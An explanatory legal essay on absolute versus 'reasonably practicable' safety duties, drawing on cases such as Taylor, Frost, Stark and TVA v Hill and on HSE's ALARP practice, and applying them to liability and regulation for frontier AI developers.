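# Legal duties that demand impossible guarantees: how courts and regulators read them, and how to draft frontier AI safety law

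## What an absolute duty is, and why some cannot be met

An absolute duty is a legal duty to bring about a result, with no exception for cost, difficulty or lack of fault. Suppose a law tells a factory owner to "ensure that the machine injures nobody". If the machine takes off a worker's finger, the owner has broken the law, even if she had fitted the best guard on the market, trained the worker and inspected the machine that morning. A qualified duty includes limiting words, such as "take reasonable steps" or, in the usual British wording, "so far as is reasonably practicable". If the law had included such words, the accident alone would not settle whether she had broken it.

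Absolute wording appears in laws on factories, food, air pollution and much else. Nobody can guarantee that a machine will never hurt anyone, so courts and regulators have had to decide how to treat an owner who did everything right and still failed to meet the duty. Legislators writing rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, must now decide whether to use absolute wording too.

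### Result, effort and fault

French lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct (the French term for the latter refers to "means"), using names that the scholar Demogue proposed in the early twentieth century, according to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*. An obligation of result is a duty to achieve an outcome, while an obligation of conduct is a duty to make the required effort towards one. The stock example of an obligation of conduct is a doctor's duty to her patients. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* points out that holding her liable for every patient she fails to cure would be unreasonable, although she may well be liable for treating one badly. A duty of effort needs a standard for how much effort is enough. The model contract rules of OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law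 in the Caribbean, use the efforts of a reasonable person of the same kind in the same position.

International law also distinguishes duties to make best efforts from duties to achieve a result. According to the law firm summary A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the International Court of Justice said in July 2025 that states' duties under the climate treaties include both kinds. States owe best efforts on matters such as cooperating to develop cleaner technology, and a result on matters such as adopting national climate policies. The split makes sense because a government can adopt a policy simply by deciding to, but can't be sure of developing a new technology that way.

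A human rights opinion in the collection of CEJIL, a legal advocacy organisation, argues that the distinction causes confusion and that absolute prohibitions on violating rights can only be obligations of result. That works well for a ban on torture, which a state can always obey by not torturing anyone, but less well for the factory, where the outcome depends partly on metal fatigue and on what other people do.

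The choice between result and effort also decides who must prove what. Someone who owes a result carries the risk that it fails (Lando 2004, *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*). According to a case in IHRDA's African human rights collection, a claimant under an obligation of conduct must show that the other side did not make the required efforts. Under an obligation of result, she need only show that the result was not achieved, and the other side escapes liability only by proving *force majeure*, an outside event that it could neither foresee nor control. An obligation of result is therefore often slightly less than absolute. Under a duty of result, the injured worker need only prove his injury, whereas under a duty of effort he must find out how the guard worked, who last serviced it and what better guard was on sale. The owner holds most of that information.

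People often confuse strict liability with absolute duty. Strict liability concerns who pays or is penalised after the event. Liability for negligence requires fault, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. Strict liability does not require fault. *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law* (Gardner, 2014) defines it as liability that applies whatever precautions the person took and whatever she could have known. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, an American teaching text, places strict liability between negligence and what tort lawyers call absolute liability. Under absolute liability, a home insurer pays for a fire even if the owner left the stove on. Strict liability falls short of that because the defendant may still argue that the victim's own carelessness played a part.

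A person can also be liable to pay without having breached a duty. An importer owes tax on her goods however careful she was, though she did nothing wrong by importing them. Similarly, a legislature can make a firm pay for every accident without requiring it to prevent them all.

### Three kinds of impossibility

People who say that nobody can meet a duty may mean quite different things.

An absolute duty may require a logically impossible result. For example, no amount of money or invention would let someone comply with a rule that a fire door be locked to everyone and open to everyone at the same moment.

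The required result may instead be beyond present technology, or achievable only by stopping the activity. Blasting is a standard example. Open Casebook quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, as saying that blasting is likely to do harm even when the operator takes every reasonable precaution, so a contractor who must cause no damage at all can comply only by not blasting.

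The result may also be attainable but impossible to verify. An AI developer could release a model that never helps anyone build a weapon, yet no finite set of tests could have proved this before release.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can verify the result a duty requires. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the developer loses if it must prove safety but wins on the same evidence if the regulator must prove danger. When a rule contradicts itself, nobody can comply with it, whoever bears the burden, so somebody has to rewrite it or interpret it to mean something else.

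### Fuller's argument, and a correction to it

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the best-known argument against laws that demand the impossible. In *The Morality of Law* (1969), he describes a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. One failure is a code that nobody can obey. For example, it cuts the time allowed for answering a royal summons from ten days to ten seconds.

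For Fuller, law exists to govern people by rules, which assumes that they can understand a rule, follow it and answer for breaking it. A rule that nobody can follow contradicts that assumption, as does a secret or retroactive rule. Fuller thought an impossible rule was insulting as well as technically defective. In a passage reproduced in Catholic University's *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”*, he writes that ordering a person to do an impossible act conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination". At times he even denied that such a rule is law at all. Gardner disagrees and thinks an impossible rule is still a legal rule, though a bad one. This seems the better view, since courts do convict people under such rules.

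Fuller also saw why lawmakers ask for too much. A good teacher often demands more than the pupils can give, and can then honestly praise them for what they managed. But when people fall short of an impossible statute, an official must either punish them unjustly or look the other way, and looking the other way teaches everyone that the statute does not count. His argument draws on his distinction between a morality of duty, which sets the minimum for living together, and a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence. He warned that if duty reaches too high, "the iron hand of imposed obligation may stifle experiment, inspiration, and spontaneity". "Ensure that the machine injures nobody" looks very much like an aspiration drafted as a duty.

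Fuller objected to strict liability as a command, but he offered another way to understand it in dangerous trades. The law can treat a blasting company's liability as a kind of tax on blasting. The company pays for whatever damage follows, whether or not it was careless, but nobody has ordered it to do the impossible. In return, the law must clearly define which activities carry the surcharge. This fits Fuller's remark earlier in the book that people should not have to answer for chance injuries unless they enter a business whose foreseeable risks they can calculate in advance as a cost.

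Gardner thinks that Fuller misdescribed the trouble with strict liability, because avoiding liability is hardly ever impossible. There would have been no fatal blast if the defendant had bought less dynamite, and no flood if she had emptied the swimming pool a week earlier. Her problem was a lack of assurance, since she might well have caused no harm but had no way to make sure of it at the time that mattered. Gardner finds this argument in H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, who held that people should be able to predict when they will be criminally punished and to avoid it by their own choices.

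The correction matters for safety law because most of the disputed duties raise a problem of assurance and few are contradictory. It also makes the type of sanction important. In a civil suit, a loss has already happened and somebody must bear it, so any protection for the defendant comes at the claimant's expense. Liability insurance can spread the cost. A criminal penalty is meant to hurt the offender personally, and the law generally refuses to let her insure against it. Gardner therefore tolerates strict liability more readily in civil law than in criminal law, and more readily still where people can stay out of the activity. A firm that does not want to pay for blasting damage, for example, need not go into blasting. This argument is weaker for a hospital or a power station, because staying out of the business would itself do harm.

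Stephen Smith and Gardner, who is answering him, also disagree about what an absolute duty tells people to do. Smith argues that a duty to succeed must really be a duty to take certain steps, and that the law should specify them. Otherwise people have a reason to go to ridiculous lengths, such as never leaving home for fear of trespassing. Gardner replies that the duty is simply to succeed, so an owner whose machine injures nobody has complied even if she made no effort. He adds that a duty to take reasonable steps can also produce overkill, as when a nervous official bans skating in the park. Gardner is right that "ensure" and "do everything possible" are different instructions. But neither argument establishes whether absolute wording makes people overreact more often, because that depends on how people actually behave.

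### The maxim and its limits

Judges have an older tool for these cases, the Latin maxim *lex non cogit ad impossibilia*, which means that the law does not compel the impossible. In *Enso Nona v. Somawathie and Others* (1998, Sri Lanka Law Reports), the court invoked it in favour of a 95-year-old widow who had worked a paddy field alongside her husband until she was 70 and was now too ill to cultivate it herself. In a 1965 judgment (Indian Kanoon), the Supreme Court of India used it to soften a rule that freed goods from a municipal toll if the owner exported them "immediately". The judges read the word to allow a reasonable time. In another Indian appeal (also on Indian Kanoon), a statute required an electricity board to give notice of its plan to buy an undertaking, but the section had come into force too late for anyone to give that notice on time. The court treated the requirement as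 not applying. In the two Indian cases, judges used the maxim to interpret the statute. They assumed that the legislature did not intend an absurdity, and they adjusted a word or set a clause aside.

The maxim has limits. As the Sri Lankan court stated it, the law excuses a person only "in general", and only if she was not at fault and has no other remedy. Sometimes the maxim affects only what a court will order, and the duty remains. CASCAIDr's *Bristol Corporation, ex parte Hendy* (2017), a note on a 1974 English Court of Appeal decision, concerns a council with a statutory duty to rehouse a man whose home was unfit to live in. The court said that judges should not order a council to do the impossible if it is already doing all it can. Courts are less willing to excuse people from promises they made themselves. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration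 of purpose* describes New York's contract defence as narrow. In the leading case, Kel Kim (1987), a court held a roller-skating rink to its lease even though the liability insurance market had collapsed and the rink could no longer buy the insurance the lease required.

Legislatures can also override the idea behind the maxim, at least as far as fault goes. The encyclopedia entry *Strict Liability* reports that, from the mid-nineteenth century, English and American courts began to read new statutes that did not mention the defendant's state of mind as requiring no guilty mind. Commentators have criticised the practice almost unanimously, but the United States Supreme Court accepted in Balint (1922) and Dotterweich (1943) that a legislature may use criminal law to regulate without proof of moral blame. According to *Punishment without culpability*, the Court acknowledged in both cases that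 such statutes allow the conviction of innocent people, but mentioned the punishment in neither, although Balint faced up to five years in prison.

The maxim's most awkward limit for safety law follows from Gardner's point about assurance. The maxim protects a person who cannot do what the law orders, but the factory owner can comply by switching the machine off. The maxim therefore does not help her unless a court is willing to assume that the legislature wanted the factory to keep running.

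### Why legislatures write such duties anyway

Legislators know that accidents happen, so they must have other reasons for absolute wording, one of which is public signalling. *The myth of morality* describes criminal law as a set of symbolic guideposts that project values, with condemnation even for people who break the law innocently. At a worker's funeral, a minister can defend "no worker shall be injured" but not a clause that tolerates four deaths a year. The paper's theory is about criminal law in general, though, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters of any particular safety statute intended.

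Legislatures also write absolute duties because they distrust regulators. A word such as "reasonable" requires an official or a judge to exercise judgment, and a legislature that expects industry to wear that official down may prefer to leave no discretion. The Delaney clause, which the United States Congress passed in 1958, barred food additives found to cause cancer and left the Food and Drug Administration no room to weigh a tiny risk against a benefit.

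Absolute wording can also push firms to innovate. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut certain exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent within about five years, although they did not yet have the equipment to do it. If a duty requires only what is currently feasible, a manufacturer has little reason to look for better methods and some reason to keep quiet about any it has already found.

The motive with the most developed theory is deciding who should bear the cost of accidents. *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018) argues that strict liability has general advantages in controlling risk and that courts are wrong to confine it to uncommon activities. Suppose that a blasting job earns a firm £8,000 in profit but causes the neighbours £10,000 of damage on average, even with every sensible precaution. Under a negligence rule, the careful firm pays nothing and takes the job,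 leaving society £2,000 worse off. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the £10,000, so it turns the job down. Like negligence law, strict liability affects how carefully people do something, but it also affects how much of it they do.

That argument supports making the firm pay, but it does not by itself support calling the firm a wrongdoer, still less prosecuting it. Legislatures that want firms to pay have sometimes openly offered them something in return. Under American workers' compensation, according to Open Casebook, the employer pays for almost any injury at work regardless of fault. In exchange, the worker gives up the right to bring an ordinary lawsuit and receives only medical costs and lost wages, with nothing for pain and suffering.

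A statute seldom states which of these motives lay behind it, so the judge or regulator applying it has only the word "ensure" to interpret. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have responded in five main ways. They enforce the words as written, limit them by reasonableness, set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, require a process instead of an outcome, or withhold permission until the applicant has shown that the activity is safe.

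## The view that the words should be enforced as written

A judge who enforces an absolute duty as written asks only whether the required result was achieved. Defenders of this approach argue partly from fairness. A firm chooses to run the railway or the factory, keeps the profit and knows the equipment better than anyone it might hurt, so it should bear the cost when the equipment fails. Defenders also make a constitutional argument that if the legislature left out the word "reasonable", a judge who adds it has changed the law, and officials can exploit the change as easily as firms. Finally, they argue that a duty that applies however hard it is to meet gives firms a reason to invent something safer, and closes down activities that nobody can make safe.

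### Drawbars, a grindstone and a bicycle

George Taylor, a brakeman on an American freight train, was crushed when he stepped between two cars to couple them. His family's claim rested on the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which regulated the height of drawbars, the bars that join one car to the next. The centre of a drawbar had to be 34½ inches above the rails on an empty car and could be up to three inches lower on a loaded one. The Act barred cars that failed this standard from interstate traffic. Drawbars sink with ordinary use, and crews raise them again with metal wedges. The railway argued that it had met its duty by supplying properly built cars, plenty of wedges and competent staff, and by taking reasonable care.

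In *St Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v Taylor* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. Congress had meant to "supplant the qualified duty of the common law with an absolute duty", and the judges refused to soften the statute on the ground that it was harsh. They also doubted that it was harsh, because somebody has to bear the hardship when a worker dies for lack of a safe drawbar, and Congress could sensibly place it on "those who could measurably control their causes". The railway still won a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a fully loaded car's drawbars must stand at exactly 31½ inches.

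The duty in *Taylor* was absolute, but the railway could have met it, since anyone could measure a drawbar with a ruler before the train left. The case is therefore strong authority for enforcing clear words, but much weaker authority for enforcing a duty when nobody can verify the result it requires.

Federal judges soon applied the same reading when the government sued railways for penalties, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did in *Atchison, T. & S. F. Ry. Co. v. United States* (1909). Congress responded in 1910 by exempting railways from penalties if a car became defective on the road and they hauled it to the nearest available repair point. They remained liable for compensation if the move injured a worker.

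*John Summers v Frost* was a harder case, because compliance would have made the machine useless. Section 14(1) of Britain's Factories Act 1937 required "every dangerous part of any machinery" to be "securely fenced", unless its position or construction already made it as safe as a fence would. Mr Frost, an experienced fitter, was grinding a piece of metal on a stone that turned about 1,450 times a minute. A hood covered much of the stone but left six or seven inches exposed for grinding. The metal flicked forward and carried his thumb into the stone. The trial judge dismissed his claim, remarking that a completely covered stone would be no use as a machine.

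Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954) found for Frost. The third, Lord Justice Somervell, thought that Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones", still less to make using one a crime. The company appealed to the House of Lords and lost again. The law reporters' headings for that ruling, *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), include the phrase "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable". The word "dangerous" still limited the duty. According to a short digest of the ruling, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, the Lords asked whether the part was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury, and expected employers to foresee that workers have lapses. If injury was reasonably foreseeable, the duty applied regardless of cost or difficulty.

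Taken literally, the ruling outlawed ordinary grinding, but British workshops went on doing it. In 1970 ministers made special regulations for abrasive wheels, which allowed an exposed gap and set detailed rules for guarding the rest. In the fifteen years before that, the absolute duty had helped injured grinders claim compensation, but it had neither stopped grinding nor led to a wheel that could work when fully fenced.

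The Court of Appeal's *Stark v Post Office* (2000) concerned a postman who was delivering letters in 1994 when part of his bicycle's front brake snapped, lodged in the wheel and threw him over the handlebars. The cause was either metal fatigue or a manufacturing fault, and the trial judge found that "a perfectly rigorous examination would not have revealed this defect". The Post Office usually replaced its bicycles after ten years, and this one was in its fourteenth. Replacing it at ten years would have prevented the accident, but the judge did not think that keeping it was negligent.

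The regulation required every employer to "ensure that work equipment is maintained in an efficient state". The Post Office asked the appeal judges to add "where possible" or "as far as is reasonably practicable". The judges refused because the drafter had reused words that the House of Lords had treated as absolute since *Galashiels Gas v Millar* (1949). In that case, a lift's brake had failed for no discoverable reason. Lord Morton explained that Parliament might want such a rule to spare injured workers having to identify a precaution that the employer had neglected. A worker had to prove only that the mechanism failed and that the failure caused the accident.

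The Post Office also pointed out that a breach was a crime. Under the 1937 Act, a prosecutor had to show that the employer had failed to take all reasonable steps, but the newer legislation did not require this. The judges saw no ambiguity that would justify a more lenient reading. New regulations in 1998 kept the wording, and the Law Gazette's *Regulation 5(1) of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* states that it is irrelevant whether anyone could have foreseen the injury.

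### A dam stopped for a fish

The constitutional argument had its biggest test in a case about a dam in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish that apparently lived only in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 required federal agencies to take the action necessary to "insure" that their projects "do not jeopardize the continued existence" of an endangered species. By the time local opponents got their case to trial, the dam was about 80 per cent complete, and abandoning it would have wasted some $53 million. The trial judge let the work continue because he did not believe Congress had wanted such an unreasonable result.

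In *TVA v Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Its best evidence was that a 1966 law had required agencies to preserve habitats only "insofar as is practicable" and consistent with their main purposes, and Congress dropped that qualification in 1973. Chief Justice Burger concluded that Congress wanted to stop species from dying out "whatever the cost". He added that judges had no authority to weigh $100 million against something that Congress regarded as beyond price. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, objects that "whatever the cost" has no basis in the statute's text. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but the result did not depend on the phrase, because TVA admitted that closing the dam would probably wipe out the known population, which is hard to reconcile with any meaning of "insure".

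Congress reacted within months by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project if they found that it had no reasonable alternative, was in the public interest and had benefits that clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. The Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979) records that the members exempted a dam in Wyoming, on condition that its builders released water and paid $7.5 million to protect the habitat of whooping cranes. They unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Their staff had found that finishing the dam was worth about as much as partly removing it and developing the valley around a free-flowing river. TVA had earlier insisted that moving the fish was the only alternative, but after it lost in court it set out the river option in a report. This is decent evidence that an absolute duty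 can force an organisation to reconsider options it had dismissed.

Supporters of the dam then bypassed the committee. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-69* (1979), a spending statute, directed TVA to complete and operate Tellico "notwithstanding" the Endangered Species Act or any other law. Three months later Congress amended section 7 to require only that agencies ensure a project was "not likely" to jeopardise a species.

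The committee still exists, and it must also grant an exemption, without any weighing, if the Defense Secretary finds one necessary for national security. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) first used this power on 31 March 2026, when it exempted all oil and gas activity under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico. Its order kept the existing protective measures, but the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, in *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, doubts that anyone can enforce them under the Act. The Secretary acknowledged that drilling was not being halted, but he wanted to remove the risk that lawsuits would halt it. Environmental groups have challenged the exemption in three cases, but in June a judge dismissed as moot a separate challenge to one of the underlying wildlife analyses, according to Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses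 lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*.

Clear words did bind TVA for about fifteen months. The later history suggests that a legislature that refuses to write a limit into a duty may later create an exemption instead, and that the exemption may be broader than the word "practicable" would have been. The exemption does at least leave a public record of who decided to drop the protection.

### Paying without having done wrong

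The duty in *Stark* is coherent as a rule about who pays, but it makes little sense as an order to the Post Office, since trying harder would not have revealed the defect. The employer compensates the rider and spreads the cost through insurance. It can also compare the expected claims with the price of replacing every bicycle at ten years, and no judge has to decide which policy is reasonable. Fuller made a similar point about blasting, and Shavell gives the economic reasoning in his argument for strict liability.

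European product law is an attempt to generalise this idea. Under a directive of 1985, which Britain adopted in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product, whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the English blood service. For part of the period covered by the claims, no test could detect the virus in a donation. Mr Justice Burton still held the authority liable, reasoning that the public was entitled to expect clean blood and that it was irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the infection.

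He also gave a narrow reading to the defence for defects that the scientific knowledge of the time could not reveal. It did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could tell which bags were infected. On that reasoning, an AI developer that knows its models sometimes give dangerous answers could not escape liability by arguing that it failed to predict the particular answer that hurt someone.

Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a different approach in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), in which the steel stem of an artificial hip had broken inside a patient. He thought safety was always relative. A court could consider whether the maker could have reduced the risk, what that would have cost, what benefits the patient would have lost and whether the product met regulatory standards. He found that the hip was not defective. This approach suits products whose design involves trade-offs, since a stronger stem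 may be worse in other ways. But it brings back much of the argument about precautions that strict liability was supposed to remove. Judges can now enforce every word of the rule and still decide much of a producer's liability by how they interpret "defective", roughly as they could for factory owners with "dangerous" in *Frost*.

The European Union has since rewritten the rule. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Judges can order a producer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. These provisions address the problem Lord Morton described,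 that an injured person must explain a machine only its owner understands.

However, the directive is poorly suited to catastrophes. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but they must still prove a defect. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a weapon, the victims would have to persuade a judge that the public was entitled to expect the model to refuse. Developers can also still argue that the defect was undiscoverable, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

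### Strict liability for frontier AI developers

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes the fullest case for applying the approach to frontier AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He expects negligence law to fail because liability depends on whether a developer neglected some known precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer can take every recognised precaution, release the model and owe nothing when it causes a disaster. It may be more useful to ask whether to release the model at all, but judges in negligence cases seldom do.

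Weil therefore wants courts or legislatures to treat training and releasing advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, a category in American law that includes blasting. An activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using AI is now common, but only a few firms train frontier models. Because the developer would pay for the harm that its systems' dangerous capabilities caused, it would have reason to find the cheapest way of preventing that harm. A regulator would not need to know the right precautions in advance, whereas it would under a statute such as California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required written safety plans.

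Strict liability alone cannot make a developer pay for all the harm it causes if that harm would bankrupt it. Suppose that a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing £1 trillion of harm, and that the developer and its insurers could pay at most £20 billion. The expected harm is £100 million, but the developer and its insurers expect to pay only £2 million, which leaves other people to bear the remaining £98 million.

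Weil proposes collecting the missing amount from smaller accidents. Suppose the same weakness also has a one in 100 chance of causing a £5 million accident that the firm can survive. If a court added £9.8 billion in punitive damages to that smaller claim, the firm's expected liability would rise by £98 million, which would correct its incentives. Weil would allow such awards even without malice or recklessness. He would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them.

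The arithmetic works, but the punitive award in the example, at 1,960 times the compensation, would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A legislature might get further than a judge by charging a fee for risk, but it would then need the risk estimates that liability was meant to make unnecessary. The scheme also relies on smaller accidents revealing the same weakness before a catastrophe happens. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, there is no earlier claim in which a court could award the damages.

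Strict liability for frontier AI is therefore most convincing for harms that a developer can pay for. For larger harms, it needs compulsory insurance or some control before release, and insurers can cover only losses they are willing to price and able to fund.

### Criminal blame and Britain's retreat

A legislature that cannot rely on damages may turn to prosecution. But Gardner's contrast between civil and criminal liability implies that the argument that makes absolute liability coherent does not extend to punishment. A conviction would label the Post Office a wrongdoer, even though no inspection would have revealed the fault. Prosecutors can decline to bring such cases, but then a firm's protection depends on their restraint.

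In 2011, as Britain retreated from absolute duties, the government published an independent review of health and safety law by Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London. He found no case for radically changing the legislation and thought that people often misapplied it. But he objected to regulations that made employers liable even when they could have done nothing more. He recommended that ministers review these regulations and either add "reasonably practicable" where strict liability was not absolutely necessary or stop injured people from suing for breaches of them.

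Parliament went further in section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, which removed the right to sue for breach of health and safety regulations in general, including those that already had a reasonableness limit, unless regulations restored it. Ministers restored it for new and expectant mothers. The criminal duties stayed as they were. An employer whose bicycle has an undetectable crack still commits an offence on the literal words, but the injured postman must now normally prove negligence. A 1969 Act treats the employer as negligent too if the crack was the fault of a third party such as the manufacturer. If the metal wore out and nobody was at fault, the postman bears the loss.

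Congress did the reverse for the railways in 1910, when it relaxed the penalty and kept the compensation. Löfstedt reasonably objected to blaming careful employers, but removing the civil claim did not address that objection. The railway approach is the better precedent for frontier AI. A developer could owe compensation whenever its model causes a defined harm, but face criminal penalties only if it could have acted differently.

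## The British answer: safety so far as is reasonably practicable

Löfstedt wanted ministers to add the words "reasonably practicable" to regulations that lacked them. Britain's main safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, had contained them for almost forty years. Section 2 requires every employer to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable," the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires the employer to run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not put at risk the health or safety of other people, such as visitors, neighbours and the staff of other firms. Under section 40, a firm prosecuted for breaching either duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

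The three sections depend on one another. Without the limit of reasonable practicability, an employer as careful as the Post Office was in the cracked brake case could be guilty of a crime. Because of section 40, prosecutors do not have to identify the precaution the employer failed to take, in a workplace the employer knows far better than they do. Under the Act, a factory owner whose machine cuts off someone's finger must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and if she does, she has committed no offence.

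Breaching the duties is a crime, with unlimited fines for companies and up to two years in prison for individuals. Injured people cannot sue under sections 2 and 3. Parliament passed the Act after a committee under Lord Robens complained in 1972 that Britain had too many detailed safety rules and that employers relied on them instead of thinking for themselves.

### The mine and the two scales

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. A travelling road is a passage that miners use to get about underground. The owner could escape liability for a breach only by proving that avoiding or preventing it was not reasonably practicable. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* describes how a colliery timberman died when part of the side of a road fell on him because of a latent defect. More than half of the roads already had artificial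 supports, but this one had none, and the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably provide them.

The Court of Appeal held the Board liable in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

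The Board might have won if it had weighed the risk against the cost of propping. Since the defect was hidden, the risk on that stretch of road may have looked small, and propping every such road may have been very expensive. But the Board had to prove this, and it had no assessment to rely on.

In *Stark*, the Post Office could not have escaped liability by showing that replacing every bicycle after ten years would cost far more than the risk justified, whereas the Coal Board could have made that kind of argument. The "reasonably practicable" test therefore gives firms a reason to examine their risks in advance and keep a record, which an absolute duty does not do directly.

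### How inspectors apply the test

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Act in most British workplaces. Engineers usually call the standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE treats this as the same test as the Act's "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's published principles explain how inspectors should apply the test, but only the courts can finally decide whether a firm has complied.

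Inspectors usually begin with relevant good practice rather than a calculation. Good practice means established precautions that HSE accepts as meeting the legal standard for the risk in question. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, professionals and others. A firm that follows good practice does not normally have to weigh costs and risks itself, because others did so when they established the practice. A firm that prefers another method must satisfy HSE that it is at least as effective.

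Good practice can differ from what most firms do. An entire industry can fall below the standard, and a practice that was once adequate can become outdated as technology improves. If a few firms adopt an unusually strict precaution, inspectors should not require it of other firms until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

When a new technology has no good practice to follow, the firm must adopt whatever existing practice fits, look for further ways of reducing the risk and compare each one with its cost. The presumption is that it will adopt these further measures. Common sense is often enough to make the comparison. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people would obviously not be. For complicated or very dangerous activities,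 HSE may expect a formal cost-benefit analysis, though it treats the result as only one consideration among several.

Several rules stop firms from biasing the calculation. They can count the cost of buying, running and maintaining a precaution, along with production lost while they install it, but they must subtract any savings. They cannot argue that they are unable to afford a precaution, because HSE ignores a firm's size and finances so that competitors face the same standard. If several precautions pass the test, the firm must choose the option, or combination, that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as effective. HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each.

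HSE has never set a number for gross disproportion. It thinks cost should be allowed to exceed benefit by a wider margin as the risk grows, and bases this view on Tucker's remark. It concedes that no authoritative case decides the point.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine guard would cut each worker's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and protect 20 workers for 10 years. It would avert 20 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 expected deaths. If the analyst values each death averted at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify spending more than that. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must fit the guard unless it costs more than three times the benefit, or £120,000. A £100,000 guard would therefore be compulsory, although it costs two and a half times its estimated benefit.

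The answer depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the guard actually cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000, the ceiling falls to £12,000. Accident records can narrow that uncertainty for a common machine. HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences, so the calculation is least reliable for the worst accidents. In its view, the bias towards safety partly compensates for this.

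An employer can pass the test and still have an accident. HSE calls this uncomfortable but inescapable, since nobody can remove all the risk from an activity without stopping it. HSE also accepts that an old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding protection to existing equipment can cost much more than designing it in from the start.

The test seldom addresses whether an activity should happen at all, a weakness Weil also sees in negligence law. In HSE's view, an inspector cannot reject a dangerous design if the essence of the business depends on it, but can still insist on reducing its risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare. Regulators have partly filled the gap with numerical limits on tolerable risk, which come from policy rather than from Asquith's weighing of risk against sacrifice.

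### What the firm must prove

An employer can break the 1974 Act even if nobody is harmed. In a 1993 case about Legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had breathed in the bacteria.

Making the accused prove its defence is in tension with the presumption of innocence. In *R v Davies* (2002), an employer argued that section 40 breached his right to a fair trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that people who choose to run a business accept duties towards those it may hurt, and should know what precautions they considered and why they rejected them. The defendant need only show that his defence is more likely true than not. The court also relied on the fact that the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. Parliament weakened that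 reason in 2008, when it made prison available for most offences under the Act. Gardner's concern about strict criminal liability is weaker here than in *Stark*, but it still applies, because a careful employer with poor evidence can be convicted.

Two of HTM's workers died when a mobile lighting tower they were moving touched an overhead power line. In *R v HTM* (2006), the company wanted to argue that it had trained them and could not have foreseen that they would move the tower while it was raised. Prosecutors objected that foreseeability was irrelevant to a duty to "ensure" safety. The Court of Appeal allowed the evidence because nobody can judge whether a precaution was worth taking without knowing how likely the accident seemed. The decision was consistent with an earlier House of Lords ruling, *Austin Rover* (1990). A digest of *Edwards v National Coal Board* summarises that ruling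 as making foreseeable risk and the cost of prevention the relevant factors.

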